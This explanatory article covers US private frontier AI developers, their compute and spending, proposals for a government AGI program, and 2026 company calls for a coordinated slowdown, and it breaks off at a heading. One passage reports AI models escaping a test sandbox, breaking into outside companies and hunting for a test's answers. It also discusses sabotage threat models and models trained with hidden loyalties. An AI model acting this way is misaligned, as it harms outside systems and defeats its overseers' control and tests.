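# Private AI companies in the United States and their place in risk-reduction agreements

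## Why companies, not the state, build frontier AI in the United States

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the United States. The five leading developers are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI. The federal government funds research, buys finished products and can restrict them by law, but it has no known program to train models this capable. By contrast, it ran the Manhattan Project itself to build the atomic bomb. Relying on private companies complicates diplomacy, because if Washington promises another government to limit some danger from AI, it is making a promise about the conduct of firms it does not own.

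A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current ability. A risk-reduction agreement is any arrangement, binding or not, in which governments, companies or both accept limits or duties to lower the dangers of AI. The term covers treaties and much weaker arrangements. A company may make a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces. Rival states may agree on a confidence-building measure, a modest step such as a hotline or a notice of incidents that makes them less likely to misread each other.

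### The developers and their suppliers

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, provides estimates for a rough comparison of the five developers' computing power. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% range | Where it comes from |
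|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent company, Meta, plus some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

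The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been ahead. The numbers also go out of date quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, which sell access to computing power. The suppliers in the table come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. SpaceX has since become an Anthropic supplier too, although its own models compete with Anthropic's Claude. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the price as $1.25 billion a month through 2029. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, but Epoch AI judges their labs much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, an agreement that capped computing power would have to reach companies such as Oracle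 and CoreWeave, which are not leading AI developers.

Even fewer firms operate further up the supply chain. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's own chips provide much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

### The size of the private lead

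The gap is clearest in spending. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion. In 2025, Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion (CFO Dive) and Alphabet between $91 billion and $93 billion (Fortune, 2025).

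The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) has two tables of federal AI spending, which together total about $4.2 billion for AI research in fiscal year 2025. Amazon and Alphabet together planned to spend about fifty times that on capital projects in 2025. For fiscal 2026 the president requested $2.8 billion, a cut of about a third. The five companies' spending plans for the year total nearly three hundred times that request.

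This comparison is inexact. Capital spending pays for buildings and chips, many of which serve ordinary cloud customers, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. The federal number covers research but not what agencies pay for AI products. The Council points out that agencies also tend to end up with more than the president requests. Intelligence work is probably missing as well, since the National Security Agency and the intelligence community's research arm take part in the program but have no lines in the budget tables. Still, a hidden program would have to be very large to close the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts the 2026 request for federal research in every field, from medicine to weapons, at $181.4 billion, which is less than either Amazon or Alphabet plans to spend.

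Anthropic's monthly rent to SpaceX is slightly more than the $1.2 billion that the White House proposed for AI supercomputers in its fiscal 2027 budget (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*).

Companies also produce the large majority of notable AI models. Stanford HAI, using a list that Epoch AI curates by hand, counts 95 such models worldwide in 2025. Industry made 87 of them, or 91.6%, and academia working alone made one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Anthropic seven, xAI five and Meta three. No US federal laboratory is among the twenty organizations with the most releases. The list is selective, so small differences in it mean little, but a few judgment calls could not account for the gap between industry and academia.

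Epoch AI estimates that companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% by 2025. Many of the leading early machines belonged to governments and universities, including Summit, a US government supercomputer. Companies' share rose because their capacity grew 2.7-fold a year, while public capacity grew 1.8-fold.

### What put companies ahead

Customers are the most obvious cause. A company that expects to sell a model to millions of users can justify training costs that no research agency could. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. By October it was $50 billion, about $20 billion less than earlier reports had suggested (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than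 previously reported*). Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

This demand may not repay the cost of training, despite its rapid growth. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as nearly $4.6 billion, and *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion that year. Investors covered the loss because they expected that customers would eventually cover the costs. The position improved in 2026, when revenue reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, but *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (The Next Web) put projected operating profit for the second quarter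 at $559 million, a margin of roughly 5%. Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for computing.

Companies can build frontier AI in the United States partly because private investors fund them. Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to Quartz, citing the AI Index. The Chinese figure leaves out a lot of funding, since state-backed funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. Much of the money in the United States comes from companies that also sell computing power to AI developers. In April 2026, Amazon committed another $25 billion in equity to Anthropic, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and that same month Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years.

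Private investors can also pull back. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, four of the five big spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that they spent more on investments than their operations brought in. On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of this spending. A developer that depends on private investment has a strong reason not to announce that it will slow down.

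The large technology companies had a further advantage because Google, Microsoft and Amazon already ran data centers for search, advertising and cloud customers before language models became a product. The same chips can train a model, serve a cloud customer or choose which advertisement to show, so a company that overestimates demand for one use can often shift capacity to another. A government laboratory with a single mission could not spread its risk this way. Google also designs its own AI chips, and largely because of them it held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Demand for its cloud services was also growing. Fortune (2026) reported in April 2026 that Google's quarterly cloud revenue had risen 63% in a year to $20 billion, with a backlog of $462 billion in signed business.

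Pay also matters, though how much is hard to measure. Federal law caps ordinary civil service salaries at about $200,000 a year. A frontier developer can offer several times that, much of it in shares that have multiplied in value. Researchers also want access to large numbers of chips, which the companies have. The supply of researchers is tightening, which favors the employers that can pay most. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017.

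The Defense Department's research agency paid for much of the early academic work on AI from the 1960s onward, and a 1991 law set up the program that still coordinates federal computing research. But the federal government never turned that research into production. This is partly a matter of policy, since the National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". The 2026 request divides the main AI budget among eighteen agencies and offices, none of which has the job of building a frontier model. The amounts range from $412 million for the National Science Foundation to half a million dollars for the Treasury.

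The US government also tends to buy technology rather than build it. Since 1994, federal law has required agencies to prefer commercial products where these meet their needs, and even in defense the government usually sets the specifications and pays contractors to do the building. In keeping with this practice, the Defense Department signed contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These sums are small for the companies. At OpenAI's October rate, $200 million is less than half a percent of a year's revenue. Unlike makers of fighter aircraft, AI developers do not depend on the government as their main customer, so it has less power to steer them through purchasing, one of its usual ways of influencing an industry.

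### Why there are several developers

These causes explain why companies lead, but not why there are several. One reason is that the basic methods were public. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. For some years, a new entrant could learn much of what it needed from papers. Developers now share less. They released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their most resource-intensive models or of their training data.

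Know-how spreads between AI companies even when they stop publishing, because employees take it with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023. California, home to most of the leading developers, does not enforce contract clauses that forbid departing employees to join or start a competitor.

The newcomers got most of their money and chips from cloud companies, for which a developer is both an investment and a data center customer. Microsoft financed OpenAI and supplied its computing. Amazon, which had no leading model of its own, did the same for Anthropic. Oracle joined OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank in the Stargate project, which is building a very large data center in Abilene, Texas (S&P Global, 2025). Google also supplies Anthropic, though it runs one of Anthropic's strongest rivals.

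There is considerable evidence that high costs are instead concentrating the industry. In 2023 Tim Fist, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that training a frontier system cost tens of millions of dollars. That figure is for one training run, while OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 covers all its computing, so the two are not directly comparable, but few organizations can raise even $5 billion. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. S&P Global (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as dominating the market for models, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says these two may rapidly increase their share of the world's computing power over the next few years. Some smaller developers have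 already lost their independence. Microsoft hired away most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in 2024, and xAI is now part of SpaceX.

However, xAI went from its founding to a place among the top five in under three years, and at the end of 2025 the largest of the five used about three times as much computing power as the smallest. That gap is wide, but it hardly gives the largest company a monopoly. A small group of developers, perhaps smaller than today's, seems the most likely outcome for the next few years. Having few companies makes a risk-reduction agreement easier to negotiate, but as long as there are at least two, each still has to worry about a rival.

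### What the government holds and what it lacks

The federal government can still influence AI companies in several ways. It can refuse to buy from a company or make safety measures a condition of purchase, though the contract sizes above suggest that this affects a company's reputation more than its revenue. It also controls exports, and the Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Officials could in principle apply similar rules to AI models, an option that Fist raised in 2023.

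The federal government also has knowledge that companies cannot lawfully gather for themselves. Nuclear weapon designs are secret by law, so a developer needs help from people with security clearances to find out whether its model reveals too much about them. The government can also influence companies through energy and land. Federal agencies regulate interstate power transmission and own a great deal of land, and in 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centers. However, states, counties and towns issue most of the permits that a data center needs.

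Law is the strongest instrument for binding AI companies. Congress can impose duties on every developer in the country at once, and the executive branch has already begun to act as a gatekeeper for new models. An international promise will usually need an implementing law, which is a national law that turns the state's promise into duties for the firms and people under its authority. Without one, the promise binds only the government, though companies may have made commitments of their own.

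Even with such a law, a government that signed an agreement would depend on the companies for information, because they hold the models and the data and employ most of the people who understand them. This dependence was visible in July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Fist observed that the seven included most of the actors with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems, which made their commitments worth having. He also wanted the companies to have some way to prove that they had kept them. Checking whether another party is keeping an agreement is called verification, and it is harder now that the largest developers publish so little about how they train their models. A foreign government would have to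 trust what the U.S. government said about its companies, and the U.S. government would first have to find out what those companies were doing.

The companies cannot easily reduce the danger by holding back on their own. They face a collective action problem, in which all would gain from restraint but each gains more by not restraining itself. A developer that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals, while the danger remains almost as large.

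Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta conceded in a 2026 petition that no single lab could ease off under competitive pressure, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The same logic applies between countries. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led its closest Chinese competitor by just 2.7 percentage points, Quartz reports, so an agreement among American firms alone would leave out rivals that are almost level with them.

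## Proposals for a single government program

The federal government could get around this difficulty by no longer depending on several private developers. It could build frontier AI itself, buy the companies that build it, or merge their work into one project under its control. Advocates often cite the Manhattan Project as a model, although private companies did much of its work.

### What the Manhattan Project was

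Between 1942 and 1945 the US Army paid for the atomic bomb and owned the plants, while contractors built and ran most of the sites. DuPont designed, built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. Contractors still run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories.

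The government's legal monopoly on nuclear material dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, and of nearly every plant that could produce them. Companies could not own power reactors until 1954 or the fuel for them until 1964. Congress could establish this monopoly cheaply because the government already owned the plants and no private market in plutonium existed. AI developers, by contrast, own their models, have customers for them and owe their investors a return.

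### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every cognitive domain. The proposal was the first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted to approve.

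Under the Commission's two measures, Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that moves defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. The recommendation does not mention public ownership, and nothing in it would stop the companies from building AI for other customers. The measures could have left the same developers competing, with more money and better access to chips.

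Congress has not created the program, and the Commission's later public proposals on AI are narrower. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes tracking technology for advanced chips and a rule that foreign users could access some of those chips only by renting them through the cloud. It also proposes a government-owned, contractor-operated drone factory, the same arrangement used at Hanford. One item on technology competition with China is in a classified annex, so the Commission may not have dropped the AGI idea. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists security reviews of Chinese AI models and new conditions on chip exports among the Commission's 2026 recommendations, but no AGI program.

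### The Genesis Mission

In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order of November 24, President Trump also drew the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The order put the Department of Energy in charge of a national effort to speed up research with AI. The Department of Energy (2025) set a ten-year goal of making American scientists and engineers twice as productive and doubling the impact of their work. The department is to build a platform that combines federal computing with scientific data and trains models for scientific work. The plan does not include training a general-purpose model to rival those of OpenAI or Google.

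The Genesis Mission also depends on companies. It will use proprietary data as well as the government's own, according to Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025), and the order lists industry partners' computing among the available resources. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. The mission better equips the government to use AI, but it gives officials no new power over how fast the companies develop it.

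### Public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 the president said that the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic did not take part. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5% government stake in each leading company.

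A stake of that size would bring in money without giving the government control. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Owning shares could also make it harder for the government to restrain the companies, because slowing them down would reduce the value of its own holding.

Some commentators want the government to take much more than a minority stake in AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, noting that major technological revolutions always bring calls for central management or state ownership. That pattern is a reason for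 caution, but at least one of those calls was right, since few people today would want private firms to own plutonium for bombs.

Nationalization does not appear to be near. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies, chips and data centers, but not public ownership, among the subjects on which lawmakers have promised investigations and oversight.

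### The case for one program

A single program would have no domestic rival, which would remove the collective action problem inside the United States. Nuclear testing was simpler to suspend because the government owned every American weapon. President Eisenhower needed no company's consent when he offered to suspend American tests in August 1958, and from that November neither superpower tested for almost three years. A president who wanted to pause AI training today would have to persuade or compel at least five companies.

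Fewer projects would also mean fewer chances for one of them to build a dangerous system by mistake. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, adds the argument that the United States might pull further ahead of China if it pooled its computing power. The larger lead could allow it to pause at the most dangerous stage, between AI that matches humans and AI that far exceeds them.

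Security is another reason to centralize. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model and isn't bound by its developer's promises. One project would have fewer systems to secure than five, and it could use the protection that the government gives its most secret work.

Finally, with a single program, a foreign government would know whom to negotiate with, and inspectors would have one organization to check. This would make an agreement easier to carry out but would not make governments want one. In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, all in government hands, and proposed to place atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

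### The replies

Merging the companies may reduce domestic racing less than it seems. Forethought points out that teams inside one project can race each other, and that regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The size of these effects is uncertain, and a company under pressure to release its next model may not put safety first. Still, the drawbacks of a merger are justified only if it works much better than regulation would.

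The effect on China is the largest uncertainty. Beijing might respond by centralizing its own AI work, which could cancel the American gain. A merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic. Forethought adds that if Washington justified the program as a way to beat China, officials would find it politically hard to pause even with a comfortable lead. The Commission's proposal has this weakness because its stated purpose is to race.

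*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes further and warns of sabotage. It describes a government project in a desert compound to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Satellites could see the compound and missiles could reach it, and China would have a strong reason to stop the project before it gave the United States lasting dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each power knows that rivals will disable any project that threatens them, first through spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. Burying the computers would not solve the problem, since construction would take three to five times as long and insiders and hackers could still sabotage the project.

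This objection applies to the project's aim more than to its owner. The Commission's recommendation does not mention a compound, and the companies' own data centers are just as easy to see and to hit. Hendrycks and his coauthors themselves write that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". If China came to believe that one of these was about to give the United States permanent superiority, private ownership would offer little protection. But a state program would make that belief more likely, especially if the law creating it described a race. A program with a mandate for safety and foreign inspection might alarm Beijing less, but no US government body has proposed one.

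The danger of concentrated power is harder to address. In a single project, the people who controlled the most capable AI would be close to the president, and no American competitor would have comparable systems. Forethought worries that such a group could use AI to seize power, for instance by training models with hidden loyalties that few outsiders would have the skill to detect. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a more extreme case, in which progress is so fast that the first successful project becomes in effect a world government. Designers could add safeguards, such as outside audits and a duty to let companies sell services based on the project's models. But a later government could drop these safeguards by changing its policy, whereas a private company cannot remove its competitors that way.

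A government body that both runs a technology and polices it can hide the harm it does, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. In December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine over eastern Washington in a secret test, and the public did not learn of it until 1986. Congress split the Commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Private developers also keep secrets, but their rivals, customers and departing employees make that harder.

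Forethought concludes that centralizing is "probably net bad", mainly because of concentrated power, but stresses its uncertainty. The conclusion depends heavily on how likely one thinks humans are to lose control of advanced AI. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which it says is lower than many other estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% could reasonably accept more political danger in return for fewer projects, provided the single project really would slow down.

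### The cost of a takeover

The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. The president probably could not take over AI companies without Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills on his own.

A single government program would be very expensive. Hendrycks and his coauthors put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US gross domestic product, while the five largest investors in AI plan capital spending of more than 2% for 2026. A government that bought Anthropic would also take on its roughly $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases, and would get models and staff but few data centers. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, the government would have to separate the AI laboratories from much larger businesses that share their chips and engineers.

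Employees could resign, and many of the best are foreign. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect that a large fraction of the top researchers on such a project would have to be Chinese nationals, and non-citizens cannot ordinarily get a security clearance. A new program that left the companies alone would avoid most of these problems, but it would add another developer to the race.

### Between private development and a state program

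A public-private consortium could centralize only the riskiest work. In one version that Forethought describes, a central project would do the main training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Customers could still choose between suppliers. But companies that no longer trained frontier models might gradually lose the expertise to judge whether the central project was behaving well.

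Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) extends the idea to a coalition of governments. One model the series discusses is Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its American member was Comsat, a company with private shareholders that Congress had created for the purpose. The precedent shows that the United States can join such a body without nationalizing an industry. But Comsat was a new company with a legal monopoly. An AI consortium would have to bring in existing rivals, and antitrust law, which restricts agreements that suppress competition, could block this unless Congress made an exception.

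The government could also gain control gradually, through contracts and security rules. Contracts are weaker than security rules because a company can refuse the terms, as Anthropic did in 2026 in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several projects, either by supplying security or by setting strict standards that companies must meet. That would provide much of the benefit of a single program without a merger. The danger of gradual control is that officials could build up a great deal of influence over the companies without Congress ever voting on it.

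Forethought's other proposal is to keep several developers but require each to get a central body's approval before it trains a significantly more capable model. This looks like the best of these designs for a risk-reduction agreement. It would let the government stop a dangerous training run, which is the main advantage of owning the program, and leave competitors in place to notice if officials favored one company or ignored a risk. It would not end the race with China, and the approving body would need enough expertise to overrule the companies. Congress would have to pass a law giving the body its power, but the government would not have to buy anything.

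## The 2026 calls by AI companies for a coordinated slowdown

No US body had the power to approve training runs in 2026, so the pace of frontier AI depended largely on the companies. That year, the heads of several of them said publicly that development should slow down, and that no company could safely slow down alone. They wanted a coordinated slowdown, in which several developers slow or pause AI development under shared conditions. The companies usually call this "pacing", which can mean anything from a short wait between models to a near stop.

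### From a dropped pledge to a joint appeal

In the safety policy it adopted in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to Quartz, which cites Bloomberg, the company presented the change as a response to a regulatory climate that favored national competitiveness over precaution.

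On June 4 Anthropic called for a way to pause together with others. It was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that this has not happened and may never happen, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. By May 2026 Claude, the company's model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In a recurring test of how much Claude can speed up a small AI training program, its average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude was still much weaker at judging which problems were worth working on. Anthropic reported these figures about its own product, and Favaro and Clark warn that counting lines of code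 exaggerates the gain in productivity.

Favaro and Clark set demanding conditions for a pause. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic "expect[s]" that under such a system it would slow down or pause if the others verifiably did, but it does not promise to, and nobody has built the system. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. They concede that one company could pause immediately, but say this would mainly change which company was ahead.

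On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was an unreleased research model. Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers, detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. A government that had promised to report such incidents to another government would therefore have learned of this one late if it had relied on OpenAI. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had entered outside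 systems during tests.

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed.

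Support varied widely between companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* reproduces a count from the evening of July 28, with percentages based on LinkedIn staff numbers. It lists 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google DeepMind (1.9%). Many Meta employees signed, but SpaceX's AI staff were conspicuously absent. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, although OpenAI's wording was more cautious. It said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the petition's language.

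Mowshowitz liked that people could sign the statement without believing that a slowdown was already necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought it played down the danger. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. A blunter statement would probably have attracted fewer signatures, but this one contains no trigger, limit or penalty, and an employee's signature does not bind the employer.

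### The September essay and the replies

Amodei published a more specific plan on September 12, shortly after one of Anthropic's researchers resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists its three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators a permanent place inside their organizations. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, to the extent possible, democratic governments would bring in authoritarian ones.

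For that last step, Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. Agreeing to test models for dangerous abilities before release would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei argued that a country gives up little strategic advantage when it slows from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared the idea with Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. The comparison has a weakness, because a state with slightly fewer missiles can still deter, while a developer that falls slightly behind in self-improving AI might fall further behind every month.

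Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He accepted that putting safety first would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). In an interview published the same day, he said the industry had to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

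Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also agreed that AI development needs to slow down, which was notable because few of his employees seem to have signed in July. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already called for a body to review models before launch, and Google was soon discussing a shared safety body with OpenAI and Anthropic. Huamani (2026) observed in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* that Amodei's plan remained the most detailed, and also found tech leaders who bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

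Altman and Amodei disagreed about the law. Amodei wanted the government to waive antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption. A later lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement suggests that coordinating did carry legal risk.

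### Why a company would not stop alone

A small example with invented numbers illustrates why the companies insist on acting together. Five identical firms each decide once, without seeing the others' choices, whether to pause or continue. Each firm's score represents everything it cares about, including its own share of the danger. If all five pause, each gets 10. If all continue, each gets 5, because the danger is greater and no firm has gained on the others. A firm that continues alone gets 15, and one that pauses alone gets 2. In the cases in between, scores fall by equal steps as more rivals continue.

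| Rivals that continue | Score if the firm pauses | Score if it continues | Gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

In every row, a firm gets a higher payoff by continuing, so it will continue whatever it expects its rivals to do. All five firms reason the same way and end up with 5 each, although they could have had 10. Promises do not help, since breaking one is most profitable when everyone else keeps theirs.

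Suppose the five sign an agreement with inspections and fines. A firm that secretly continues has a probability *p* of being caught and paying a penalty *F*. If the others pause, continuing is worth 15 − *pF* on average and pausing is worth 10, so pausing is better once *pF* exceeds 5. The penalty must be more than 10 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and more than 50, over three times the best score in the game, if they catch only one in ten. This is why verification matters so much in Anthropic's June essay. When training runs are easy to hide, *p* is small, and the necessary fine may be larger than any company could pay or any government would impose.

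If one firm stays outside the agreement, beyond the inspectors' reach, and continues, the four members get 8 each instead of 10, while the outsider gets 15. The agreement can survive this, because cheating gains a member 4.5, which the same fines still deter, and 8 is better than the 5 that everyone would get without a deal. But every firm would rather be the outsider than a member, so it is hard to get anyone to sign. With two firms outside, members get 6. With three outside, the two remaining members get 4 each, so they would be better off without the agreement.

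The result is much worse for the four members if a single outsider can take the whole lead. If they then got only 2 each, they would do better with no agreement at all, however high the fines. How much one holdout matters therefore depends on whether AI progress gives the leader a modest or a decisive advantage, and nobody knows which.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes five conditions that make firms in this position more likely to cooperate. One is trust that the others will reciprocate, which affects what a firm expects but not the scores. The other four correspond to the scores: firms gain more from pausing together (the 10), lose less by pausing alone (the 2), gain less by continuing alone (the 15) and suffer more if everyone races (the 5). Fines reduce the 15. A short delay raises the 2, because a firm that waits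 six weeks alone loses far less than one that stops for a year. Askell and her coauthors also recommend joint research, more outside oversight and correcting exaggerated beliefs about the race, since a firm that wrongly thinks its rivals are reckless has less reason to hold back.

### Teams, information and real companies

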